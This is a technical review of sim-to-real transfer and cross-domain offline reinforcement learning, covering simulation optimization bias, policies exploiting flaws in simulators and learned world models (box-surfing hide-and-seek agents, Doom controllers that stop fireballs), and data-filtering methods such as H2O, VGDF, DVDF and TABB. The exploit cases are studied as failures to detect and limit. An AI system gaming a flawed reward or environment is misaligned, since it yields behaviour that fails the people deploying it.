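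A trained policy does worse in deployment than a randomly picked one if the training environment overstates reward most for bad behaviour. A flaw in a physics engine can have that effect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, retells the case of two teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so the seekers learned to surf on top of boxes to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to shove ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Neither trick would work in a real playground, so an agent that tried them there would waste its time.

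### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define this effect for simulators whose parameters are uncertain. Let ξ stand for the parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, and let J(π, ξ) be the return of policy π in the simulator with those parameters. J(π) is the average of J(π, ξ) over the whole distribution of ξ, and Ĵ_n(π) is the average over n simulators drawn from it. Training on those n simulators maximises Ĵ_n. The simulation optimization bias is

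b_n = E[ max over π of Ĵ_n(π) ] − max over π of J(π).

It is never negative. Let π* be the policy with the highest J. For any draw of n simulators, the best score is at least the score of π*. The score of π* averages J(π*) over draws, so the best score averages at least J(π*). This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

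Suppose half of the simulators set the risk of a fall on the bridge at 1% per step and half at 3%. On average, the bridge is worth 0.671 and the road 0.668. An agent that trains in a single simulator reaches a best score of 0.739 by taking the bridge if the risk is 1%, and 0.668 by taking the road if it is 3%. These scores average 0.703, which exceeds the bridge's average value by about 0.03, and this difference is the bias. It arises because the agent can switch to the road when the bridge is dangerous, so the 3% simulator lowers the best score much less than the 1% simulator raises it. With two simulators, the bias halves. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, it never increases as the number of simulators n grows.

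The bias can't be calculated directly, because that would require the best policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues therefore work with the optimality gap, G(π) = J(π*) − J(π), which is the regret of π averaged over the distribution of simulators. Its estimate from n simulators is

Ĝ_n(π) = max over π' of Ĵ_n(π') − Ĵ_n(π).

If π was trained on other simulators, the average of Ĵ_n(π) is J(π), so the average of Ĝ_n(π) is G(π) + b_n. The estimate is therefore cautious, because on average it is too high by the simulation optimization bias.

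### The SPOTA stopping rule

Muratore and colleagues used this estimate to decide when to stop training in an algorithm named SPOTA. It first trains a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators. It then trains several reference policies, each starting from the candidate but using a new set of simulators. SPOTA runs the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's set, with the same random seeds for both. The differences in return are samples of the optimality gap, and SPOTA resamples them many times to get an upper confidence limit for the average gap. If the limit is below a threshold the engineer has chosen, training stops. Otherwise, SPOTA starts again with more simulators.

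The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the references. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee finding the best policy for a set of simulators, and if every reference is mediocre, a mediocre candidate appears to have a small gap. When a reference does worse than the candidate, SPOTA looks for a better one among the other references and counts the difference as zero if it finds none. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because each round trains all the references as well as the candidate.

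The team tested the policies on two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the physical machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. SPOTA's policies transferred in most cases, as did those from EPOpt, which also trains on randomly drawn simulators but has no such stopping rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for varying the simulator during training, known as domain randomization, but gives little evidence about the stopping rule.

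The guarantee covers only targets drawn from the same distribution as the training simulators. Suppose the target's bridge has a 10% risk per step, while all the simulators have 1% or 3%. With enough simulators, the bias approaches zero, the agent settles on the bridge, and the estimated optimality gap is zero, but the agent's regret in the target is again 0.383. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge this limit. All their policies lost more on the physical cart-pole than on the ball-balancer, which they attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear.

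### The World Models experiment

A learned model of the target has no list of parameters that an engineer could vary, and its errors can be stranger than a wrong friction coefficient. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration in a scenario from the shooting game Doom, where monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs and the agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained two networks on them. The first compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the second predicted a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller to survive as long as possible in the predicted game.

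In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, certain movements made it vanish. The controller could read the predictor's internal memory, which probably made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each prediction, and tested every resulting controller over 100 episodes of the real game.

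| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Model minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

In the real game, the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than a random policy, which survived for 210 steps, so they had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, though, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have earned a perfect score there, so that result is better evidence that the model lacked the danger than that the controller searched for loopholes.

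Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the tricks unreliable and real skill more valuable, up to a point. But the best temperature could be found only by testing in the real game. An engineer who relied on scores in the model would have deployed one of the two worst controllers.

### Robot policies trained inside world models

Current world models generate video of what a robot's camera would show after each command. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used one to improve policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The policies first learned by imitation and then practised in the model, where their success rate kept rising while their success in the test environment lagged behind. The test environment in this comparison was LIBERO, itself a simulated benchmark, so the comparison isolates the learned model's errors from the other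 changes a real robot would introduce.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) report more bizarre exploits from training a humanoid robot's policy from scratch to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one predicted video, the policy moved the hand straight into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

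Errors like these can be hard to find by checking predictions one step at a time. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) compared predicted and real returns in the video game Pong, using the policy of a learned model called DIAMOND. Across 48 random seeds, the model never underestimated the return. In one game, it predicted a point that the agent did not win in the real game. Along the real trajectory, the model's one-step error around that moment was only 2 to 5 times its median. The largest error, 14 times the median, came a few steps later, when the model placed the agent's paddle a few pixels off. The false point arose because the predicted game had already drifted from the real one, and a test that restarts from real frames at every step removes that drift.

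Some world models overestimate success even before any policy has trained in them. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was prompted to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton but generated a clean, successful lift, probably because its training videos showed mostly successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this bias by feeding recorded robot commands to several models. For the baseline models, a straight line fitted to the results predicts a success rate of about 18% for a policy whose true rate is 10%, but is about right for a policy that always succeeds. The models had shown failed grasps as successful. The policies had not trained in these models, so selection cannot explain the overestimate. Optimising a policy inside such a model would add further bias.

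In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and executed the altered commands to find out which ones failed. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a publicly released model rated 79% of the failures as likely successes and was no better than chance at rating a success above a failure. Such a model is too optimistic, and its predictions also barely respond to the robot's actions.

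### What limits exploitation

Even so, practising in a flawed model can improve a policy. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose from 51% to 80% on one physical robot arm and from 16% to 29% on a less precise one, with 30 trials for each of three tasks per robot. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports a gain of 8 percentage points on a physical two-armed robot from training in an uncorrected model, and 20 after the researchers corrected the model's dynamics. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which selection on a faulty score still selects partly for true quality.

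The most direct remedy is to let the policy find the exploits and then collect real data on them. Amigo and colleagues ran their exploiting policies on the humanoid, where the box stayed on the table, and retrained the model on the recordings. After seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data to 16.5 hours of unstructured play, the final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, produced a policy that succeeded only once in 10 attempts after training in the same retrained model, so the seven rounds don't fully explain the result.

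Jiang and colleagues tested more carefully whether the source of the extra data matters. They trained their first model on 1,500 recordings of the initial policy. Adding 1,000 more recordings of that same policy raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.5% on two groups of LIBERO tasks. Adding 1,000 recordings of the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5%. They attribute the larger gain to the policy changing as it learns and moving into situations that the first recordings hardly cover. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) supports this idea with a model trained on 200 tasks, whose errors were concentrated in rarely visited states. Hansen and Wang could predict these errors without labels, for example from how much the model's predictions varied between random seeds. Sending the robot to the places with the highest predicted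 error let them adapt the model to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories.

Xu and colleagues instead found that altered demonstrations helped more than fresh failures of the current policy. With the number of failures held equal, altered demonstrations separated the model's ratings of successes and failures by 0.124, compared with 0.014 for fresh failures. Both studies may be right, because Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the ratings, while the other study measured the policy's success after training. Recordings of the current policy show where it goes, while altered demonstrations show what a different action would have done from the same starting point. The model must learn the effect of different actions for its predictions to respond to actions at all.

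Other methods leave the model unchanged and restrict how the policy uses it. Jiang and colleagues started some practice runs just before the difficult part of a task, so that errors had less time to build up. Without these later starts, the success rate fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the reward for stretches of predicted video that seem badly hallucinated.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), people steered a simulated robot inside a world model, and policies learned to imitate them. These policies performed about as well as policies trained on the same amount of real demonstrations, but no optimiser had searched the model for reward. A model's errors apparently do less harm when training does not select for them, so a model that works for imitation may still fail for reinforcement learning. *World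 Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing such models with an optimiser designed to exploit them. Eysenbach and colleagues used an ordinary simulator to track exploitation as training progressed.

### Two directions of mismatch

All these exploits rely on something that is possible in the source but not in the target. The opposite mismatch is harder to notice. Suppose the fork has a third route, a ford that leads to the town in 5 steps without risk and is therefore worth 0.98^5 = 0.904. To isolate the ford's effect, let the bridge have a 10% risk per step in both environments, so that the road is the best alternative.

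| Where the ford exists | Return in source | Return in target | Performance gap | Regret in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the source | 0.904 | 0 | 0.904 | 0.668 |
| Only in the target | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0 | 0.236 |

If the ford exists only in the simulator, the agent walks into deep water when it is deployed in the target. This failure is serious but obvious, and it shows the engineer that something is wrong with the simulator. When the ford exists only in the target, the agent takes the road and earns exactly the return the simulator predicted. Scores from the source can't reveal the reward it misses by not using the ford, because every policy that uses the ford fails there.

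The ford is a useful transition. For harmful transitions, the effects of omitting and adding them are reversed. A source that leaves out a danger, like the perfectly safe bridge or the Doom model at low temperature, produces policies that fail in the target. A source that adds dangers makes the agent avoid routes that are safe in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues require the source to allow every transition the target allows, which rules out a source that omits a real ford or real falls, but not one that adds an imaginary ford.

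The last two rows of Ha and Schmidhuber's table show that a controller can have a small performance gap and still have a large regret. At a temperature of 1.30, the predicted game was harsher than the real one, and the controller learned a cautious style. It survived for 732 steps in the model and 753 in the real game, so its performance gap was close to zero. Its regret was at least 339 steps, because the controller trained at 1.15 survived for 1,092 steps in the real game. Someone who had trained only at 1.30 would have had no sign of this regret.

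Dharna and colleagues describe a training rule that kept simulated robots from learning a whole family of movements. Simulators for training two-legged walkers usually end the episode when the torso drops below a set height, because a fallen robot would thrash about and slow down the learning. Batra and colleagues removed the rule and searched for as many different ways of moving as possible. The simulated humanoid fell over and learned to glide along by moving its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. An agent trained under the original rule could not have discovered this movement, because every attempt would have ended at the fall. Nobody tried it on a physical robot, where it might work badly or damage the machine.

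Measures against the first kind of mismatch can worsen the second. Penalizing predictions that look hallucinated also discourages good strategies that the model's training data barely covers. Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off after retraining their model on failures. On the tasks where it had rated 79% of failures as successes, retraining cut that share to 30% but raised the share of successes rated as failures from 31% to 38%. On a group of longer tasks, the released model already rated fewer than 3% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly every success as a failure.

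## What source-environment data do to value estimates for the target

Many projects have plentiful source data but only a few recordings from the target. A few thousand target transitions rarely show enough of a task for an agent to learn it, which makes training on both datasets appealing. When the agent has only recordings and can't act in either environment, researchers call the problem cross-domain offline reinforcement learning. Pooling the data gives the agent some correct information about the target, but the source's errors still affect its value estimates.

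### How a source transition biases the critic

The critic is the part of a learning agent that estimates the value function. It learns from transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s'. For each one it computes the Bellman target,

y = r + γ V(s'),

where V is its current estimate, and then moves Q(s,a) a little towards y. In a source transition, the state, action and reward are all valid for the target environment. The next state is not, because it came from P_src, so the Bellman target includes the value of a state that the action may not lead to in the target. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, point out that the correct next state isn't available during training for an arbitrary simulated state and action.

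Suppose a fraction w of the samples of some state and action come from the source. A critic trained with squared error settles on the average Bellman target for that pair, which is the action's value under the dynamics

P_mix(s'|s,a) = w P_src(s'|s,a) + (1−w) P_tar(s'|s,a).

Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, where error is measured against the correct values for an environment with these mixed dynamics. The critic therefore converges to those values, even though that environment is neither the source nor the target. More data in the same proportions would not change the values it converges to.

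On the bridge, let 90% of the samples of every step come from the source. The critic then learns a risk of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% per step, which is the risk in neither environment. At the last step before the town it learns a value of 0.98 × 0.981 = 0.961, where the true value is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, an error of 0.079. One step earlier the error is 0.146. About half of that comes from underestimating the risk of this step, and the rest comes from the inflated value of the next position. At the start of the bridge the error has grown to 0.39. In general, the error E(s) = V_mix(s) − V_tar(s) of a fixed policy follows the equation behind the first exact formula, with the mixture in place of the source:

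E(s) = γ Σ_s' [P_mix(s'|s) − P_tar(s'|s)] V_mix(s') + γ Σ_s' P_tar(s'|s) E(s').

The second sum passes the bias back to earlier states. It also means that a transition from the target environment, whose next state is correct, can still have a wrong Bellman target because the critic's value for that state is wrong.

The table shows what the critic learns for different shares of source data. The road's value is 0.668 throughout, and the bridge's true value in the target is 0.285.

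| Share of source data | Risk per step in the mixture | Learned value of the bridge | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.739 | Bridge |
| 99.5% | 1.04% | 0.736 | Bridge |
| 90% | 1.9% | 0.674 | Bridge |
| 80% | 2.8% | 0.615 | Road |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.464 | Road |
| 0% | 10% | 0.285 | Road |

The agent switches from the bridge to the road when the source share falls below eight ninths. At 80%, the critic still overvalues the bridge by 0.33, but the agent takes the road, so its regret is zero. At 90%, the error is only slightly larger, but the agent takes the bridge and its regret is 0.383.

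A pool of one million source and 5,000 target transitions, typical of the recent experiments described below, is 99.5% source data. Many algorithms avoid this imbalance by drawing half of each training batch from each dataset. This matches the 50% row only if both datasets contain the bridge equally often, because w is specific to each state and action. Source errors therefore have the most influence where target data are missing. If the people who recorded the target data avoided the bridge, for example, every bridge sample comes from the source, and the critic values the bridge at 0.739 whatever the batch ratio.

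The mixture's values can lie outside the range between those of the two environments. For example, a shortcut might have two steps, where the first always works in the source and the second never does, while the reverse is true in the target. The shortcut is then worthless in both environments, but in an equal mixture each step works half the time, so the critic values the shortcut at 0.98² × 0.25 = 0.24.

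Negative transfer occurs when adding source data leaves the policy worse than target data alone would have. For example, an agent with good target data on both routes takes the road, but adding enough source data makes it take the bridge. When target data are poor, adding source data can improve the policy, and plain pooling often works in benchmarks. However, *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* proves that without information about the shift, source data do not in general reduce the number of target samples needed.

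### Overestimating actions that the data lack

Offline learning has another well-known source of error, which arises even when all the data come from the target environment. To compute a Bellman target, many algorithms evaluate the action that the current policy would take in the next state. If the data don't contain that action, the critic's estimate is a guess. As with a simulator's errors, the policy favors actions whose values are guessed too high, and no recorded outcome corrects them. Suppose nobody in the data tried to swim across the river. If the network happens to value swimming at 0.8, the agent will prefer it to both routes.

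The two errors have different causes. Mixed dynamics bias the value estimates even if the data contain every action an unlimited number of times, and missing actions are overestimated even if the source and target are identical. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline algorithm, avoids the overestimation by learning only from recorded actions, but it would still overvalue the bridge if trained on the 90% mixture.

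*Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) derives a recursion for the error from missing data that has the same form as the one above, with the frequencies in the recordings in place of P_mix. The two errors therefore add up and propagate back through the same states. Source data can reduce the error from missing data while increasing the other. For example, recordings of simulated swimmers replace an arbitrary guess with the value of swimming in the simulator, which is an improvement only if the simulated river is realistic. Source transitions can also end in states that the target recordings never reach, where the critic has no target data on any action.

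BOSA, from *Beyond OOD State Actions* (2023), treats the problems separately. As Qiao and colleagues describe it, BOSA restricts the policy to actions that are likely under the pooled data, and excludes transitions from the critic's regression if a learned model of the target dynamics gives them too low a probability.

### Which transitions count as harmful

The methods disagree about that second restriction. H2O, by Niu and colleagues, also judges a transition by its probability in the target, but adjusts its influence gradually. It multiplies each simulated transition's squared error by P_tar(s'|s,a)/P_src(s'|s,a), which it estimates with two classifiers. It also lowers the values of simulated state-action pairs where the estimated gap is large, and raises the values of pairs in the real data.

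With exact ratios, the weighting would remove the bias on the bridge. A simulated step that stays up gets the weight 0.90/0.99 = 0.91 and a simulated fall gets 0.10/0.01 = 10, so falls make up 10% of the weighted data. But the correction depends on the one simulated step in a hundred that ends in a fall, and if the simulator never produces a fall, there are no falls to weight. Limiting the weights for stability can also undo the correction. One of the baselines in the study that introduced VGDF, described next, caps them at 1, which would leave falls at 1.1% of the weighted data and the bridge's value at 0.732. *H2O+* (2023), a successor to H2O, criticises the original for being too conservative and for relying on an explicit estimate of the gap, which is resource-intensive and prone to error.

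A source transition that is unlikely in the target may also be harmless. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this in a grid world whose source and target have different layouts. The off-dynamics method of Eysenbach and colleagues lowers the reward of source transitions that are improbable in the target. In the grid world, it penalized moves the agent needed and left it stuck in a room, although the mismatched next states had nearly the same value in the target. The paper's own method, VGDF, therefore compares values. It trains several models of the target dynamics on target data, predicts the next states that a source action would have led to there, and computes their values. It then keeps the 25% of source transitions in each batch whose next-state values best fit the values of the predicted states. The supporting theorem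 takes absolute values in the second exact formula for the performance gap to turn it into a bound.

In one set of experiments, VGDF was trained on recorded source data and 100,000 steps of interaction with the target. It achieved higher returns than H2O on four of six tasks and lower returns on two. Drawing half of each batch from each environment beat H2O on both tasks with a one-legged hopping robot, so discounting unlikely transitions, as H2O does, is not reliably better than ignoring the gap.

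DVDF, the method of Qiao and colleagues, adds a different consideration, the quality of the recorded behaviour. It gives each source transition the score

g = λ h(s,a,s') + (1−λ) Â(s,a).

Here h measures how well the transition fits the target dynamics, and the normalised advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. DVDF sets λ to 0.7, keeps the highest-scoring half of each source batch, and gives higher-scoring transitions more weight. It learns the advantage from source data alone, so its "value alignment" tests whether the action was a good one in the source. This is unrelated to VGDF's value alignment, which tests whether two next states have similar values in the target.

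The most recent of these methods, TABB, comes from Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each source transition it computes the mismatch

TBM = | (r + γV(s')) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ')) |,

where r̂ and ŝ' are the reward and next state that a learned model predicts for the target. The value function V is trained only on target data. (TABB works with learned encodings of the states, which this notation leaves out.) Each source transition then gets a weight proportional to exp(−TBM) in the critic's loss. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the mismatch is γ times the difference in next-state values that VGDF uses, so the two criteria are very close. TABB's main differences are that it needs no interaction with the target and that it reduces the weight of poor transitions instead of discarding them.

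Three deterministic cases from the bridge example separate the criteria, assuming that each method's estimates are accurate.

| Method | The real step lands on different but equally safe planks | The real step lands just over the edge, the simulated one just inside it | An accurately simulated but clumsy step on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | Harmful | Harmful | Acceptable |
| VGDF | Acceptable | Harmful | Acceptable |
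| DVDF | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| TABB | Acceptable | Harmful | Acceptable |

According to the exact formulas, VGDF and TABB are right about the planks. DVDF's extra term concerns how useful the data are for learning a good policy, which those formulas do not cover. The term can also hurt the agent by favouring data about the bridge, which the simulator overvalues, because the bridge has an advantage of 0 in the source and the road has −0.071.

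### Similar transitions with different returns

Liu and Long justify their criterion with the example of a hopping robot that lifts its leg to the same height and angle in both environments. In the source, the robot's upper body is light and it lands the jump, but in the target, its upper body is heavier and it falls two steps later. A filter based on similarity would keep the leg-lifting transition even though the returns that follow are very different.

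The observation is correct, but it doesn't show that this transition is harmful. If the leg ends up in the same state in both environments, the transition is accurate, and its Bellman target is right as long as the value of that state is right. The error comes from later transitions, where the heavier body changes what happens. TABB's own formula uses one value function for both next states, so the mismatch is zero when the states and rewards are identical, however different the eventual returns. A better argument for TABB is that it measures errors in units of value, so an error of a centimetre at the edge of the bridge counts for more than an error of a metre in the middle.

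How well this works depends on V, which TABB has to learn from very few target transitions. If they contain no falls from the bridge, V may be almost as high beyond the edge as on the planks, making the mismatch close to zero for transitions that matter greatly. Taking V as given, Liu and Long prove that the true mismatch is at most TBM + (1 + γL)ε, where ε is the prediction error and L limits how fast V changes with the state. With L = 70, the figure for the edge of the bridge, and ε = 0.01, the extra term is about 0.7, nearly the whole range of values in the example.

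Random outcomes also cause errors, because both value-based criteria score a transition by the state it happened to reach. Suppose that on the last bridge step, TABB's model correctly predicts an average next-state value of 0.90. The mismatch is then 0.098 for a simulated step that reaches the town and 0.882 for a simulated fall. TABB therefore gives the fall less than half the weight of the successful step, which lowers the apparent risk in the source data from 1% to about 0.5%, although the risk in the target is 10%. Importance weighting would have raised the apparent risk. The benchmark scores don't reveal this weakness because the simulated robots respond to commands without randomness.

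### What DVDF's experiments support

Qiao and colleagues tested DVDF on four simulated robots with restricted joints or altered limbs. Each source dataset had about a million transitions, and behaviour ranged from random to expert. The target data were either a tenth of a standard public dataset or 5,000 transitions. They added DVDF to IGDF and OTDF, two existing filters that select source data by dynamics alone. The table gives scores averaged over 20 datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

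| Change in the robot | Target data | Plain pooling (IQL) | IGDF | IGDF with DVDF | OTDF | OTDF with DVDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joints | 10% of a dataset | 47.5 | 50.1 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 58.6 |
| Altered limbs | 10% of a dataset | 50.4 | 52.0 | 59.9 | 52.1 | 57.8 |
| Restricted joints | 5,000 transitions | 8.7 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Altered limbs | 5,000 transitions | 14.9 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 18.7 |

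DVDF improves the average in every row. With 5,000 target transitions, the relative gains reach 27%, but that is a gain of three points, and the resulting policies are still poor.

DVDF keeps 50% of the source data while IGDF keeps 25%, and DVDF did worse when it kept only 25%, so part of its advantage over IGDF may come from using more data. Some results on the four expert datasets also suggest this. Each of these datasets records a single trained policy, so there is less bad behaviour to filter out. With restricted joints and a tenth of the standard target data, DVDF still improved IGDF's score on all four, but with 5,000 target transitions it raised two of the scores and lowered the other two.

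Two other experiments isolate the value term better. In a sweep over λ on four tasks, the intermediate setting of 0.7 did better overall than the dynamics score or the advantage alone. In the second experiment, half the source data came from an expert hopping robot with an enlarged head, and half from random behaviour under the target's own dynamics. Both methods kept 25% of the source data. IGDF kept only random data and scored 39, while DVDF also kept expert data and scored 67. This is good evidence that accurate dynamics are not enough when the behaviour in the data is useless, though the dataset was built to bring out that conflict.

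An advantage estimate learned from pooled source data can also mislead, because it is subject to the same mixing problem as a critic for the target. In *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave DVDF a source dataset that combined expert data from the target environment with mediocre data from a modified one. DVDF kept much of the mediocre data and scored 46. Their new method, V2A, scored 63. It infers which dynamics produced each recording, then learns advantages that take this into account.

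### What TABB's experiments support

Liu and Long used one million source and 5,000 target transitions per task. On 12 locomotion tasks, TABB averaged 48.7 points, compared with 37.6 for the best competing method, MOBODY, and 27.2 for IQL trained on the pooled data. Two of those tasks account for more than 60% of TABB's total lead over MOBODY. On eight tasks with a simulated hand, TABB averaged 56.7, MOBODY 41.7 and IQL 37.6.

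The gains are large, but the ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, does not show that the Bellman mismatch produces them. TABB weights the critic's source data, but it also trains its policy and its state-value function V on target data only. The policy therefore learns by imitating only actions recorded in the target environment, with more weight on those the critic rates highly. The ablation compares three versions on four tasks.

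| Task | Plain IQL on pooled data | TABB's weights, policy also trained on source data | Full TABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, altered limbs | 38.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted joint | 12.3 | 9.3 | 41.7 |
| Walker2d, altered limbs | 23.0 | 28.3 | 43.4 |
| Hopper, restricted joints | 58.7 | 23.4 | 64.6 |

Liu and Long present the plain IQL column as TABB without the mismatch weights. But plain IQL also trains the policy and V on source data, so the comparison removes several parts of the method at once. The middle column keeps the weights but also lets the policy imitate source actions. It does worse than plain IQL on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and recovers only a quarter of TABB's gain on Walker2d. Keeping source actions out of the policy's training clearly matters. The ablation has no version with equal weights and a policy trained on target data. That comparison would show whether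 the mismatch weights add anything.

The TABB experiments also include no version trained on the 5,000 target transitions alone, and other results suggest that such a version might do well. On HalfCheetah with altered limbs and mediocre target data, TABB scored 44.0 with each of three source datasets of different quality. With expert target data, its scores rose to between 46 and 60, while every competing method stayed below 10. This pattern would be expected if the policy mostly imitates the target data. The printed loss also suggests this, because the weights in each source batch add up to one and the loss then averages over the batch. If the code follows the formula, a whole source batch counts about as much as one target transition. Without a target-only comparison, the experiments cannot establish how much the source data helped, or whether the competing methods suffered from negative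 transfer.

Liu and Long also tested the estimated mismatch more directly. They took 10,000 source transitions, tried the same states and actions in the target environment, and computed the Bellman mismatch from the real outcomes. On both tasks tested, transitions with a higher mismatch according to TABB's model also had a higher real one. A similarity score taken from OTDF failed to rank the transitions correctly, and on one task it reversed the order. This may be because the score compares whole transitions with the target recordings, so it can also penalise accurate transitions from unfamiliar states. The test confirms the model's predicted outcomes, but it does not show that V is accurate or that the policy benefits.

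### Correcting transitions instead of selecting them

Filtering discards source data that might be usable after correction. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) keeps a source transition's next state and replaces its action with one that should lead to that state in the target. If a command moves the simulated leg by five degrees and the real leg by four, the method would substitute a stronger command that moves the real leg by five. It also adjusts the reward with a reward model, and uses a model of the target dynamics to check whether the corrected transition fits better than the original. This approach suits motors that respond too weakly or too strongly, but it cannot help if no action in the target leads to the recorded next state.

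Another approach replaces the next state's value with a pessimistic one. DROCO, from *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), predicts the next state with several models of the target environment and uses the lowest of the resulting values in the Bellman target. A version of this rule provably never overestimates the values of source actions if the states it considers include every next state possible in the target environment. On the bridge, one predicted fall sets the Bellman target to zero. The agent then takes the road, which is right when the risk is 10%. It would also take the road if the real risk were 1% and the bridge's value were 0.739, so guarding against overestimation can make it miss the better route. DROCO includes further adjustments to limit underestimation.

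## Measuring the gap from recorded transitions

Every method for filtering source data depends on an estimate of how far a source transition departs from the target dynamics. An engineer checking whether a simulator is good enough needs the same kind of estimate. Estimation usually starts with a log of states and actions from the target environment.

### Replaying a recorded run

The cheapest test starts the simulator in the first recorded state and feeds it the recorded actions one after another. The replay is "open loop", which means that the actions stay the same wherever the simulated robot ends up. Aljalbout and colleagues define the offline replay error as

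E_replay = (1/T) Σ_t ‖s_t(sim) − s_t(real)‖²,

the average squared distance between the two paths over T steps. One recorded run is enough, and the robot can stay switched off. The distance adds up metres, angles and speeds, so it depends on the units. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) rescale each state variable to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them up.

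Aljalbout and colleagues call a high replay error a strong indicator of a large reality gap. That is true only if small differences shrink over time. In the earlier example, the simulator adds an error of one millimetre per step, and the system multiplies existing differences by K. Over 50 steps, the replay error is 73 square millimetres if K = 0.9 and about 154,000 if K = 1.1, although the simulator makes the same error per step in both cases. Because no sensor is exact, the simulator's starting position will also be slightly off. With K = 1.1, a starting error of one millimetre puts even a perfect simulator 117 millimetres away after 50 steps.

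Lambert and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with neural networks that predicted small linear systems. They varied ρ, the eigenvalue that determines whether differences shrink or grow. In stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off. It got much worse as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to compute. Of all the factors they studied, the system's dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the error. Their predictors were learned models, but the same amplification affects a physics simulator.

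Replay also removes the feedback that keeps many robots stable. If an engineer replays the forces that balanced a pole on a cart, the simulated pole soon topples, even if the policy would keep it upright in both environments. The engineer can check for this effect by sending the same commands to the real robot twice. The distance between the two runs shows how much of the replay error would remain with a perfect simulator.

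Random outcomes can even make the worse simulator look better. On the bridge with a 10% risk of falling per step, a simulator with the same risk reproduces a recorded crossing step for step, including any fall, only 17% of the time. The simulator with a 1% risk does so 32% of the time, because it nearly always predicts a crossing without a fall, which is the most common outcome.

### Restarting the simulator at every step

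To remove the accumulated drift, the engineer can reset the simulator to the recorded state before each action and compare only the next state:

E_1 = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ŝ(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²,

where ŝ(s_t, a_t) is the simulator's prediction. This requires a log of the complete state, including velocities and any commands still waiting to take effect. Many robots don't record all of these.

One-step error does not show whether the errors cancel or add up. Suppose a simulator is off by one millimetre at each step and the system neither shrinks nor amplifies differences. After 50 steps, the errors typically amount to about 7 millimetres if they point in random directions along a line, but 50 millimetres if they all point the same way. The one-step error is the same in both cases. The false point in the Pong experiment described earlier also came from drift that one-step tests would not have shown.

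In a random environment, the engineer should run the simulator many times from each recorded state and average the predictions. Even then, most of the error comes from chance, so a simulator that understates the risk tenfold can have only slightly more error than an accurate one. If staying on the bridge counts as 1 and falling as 0, the accurate simulator has an expected squared error of 0.0900 per step, and the one with a tenth of the true risk has 0.0981.

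### Comparing whole distributions

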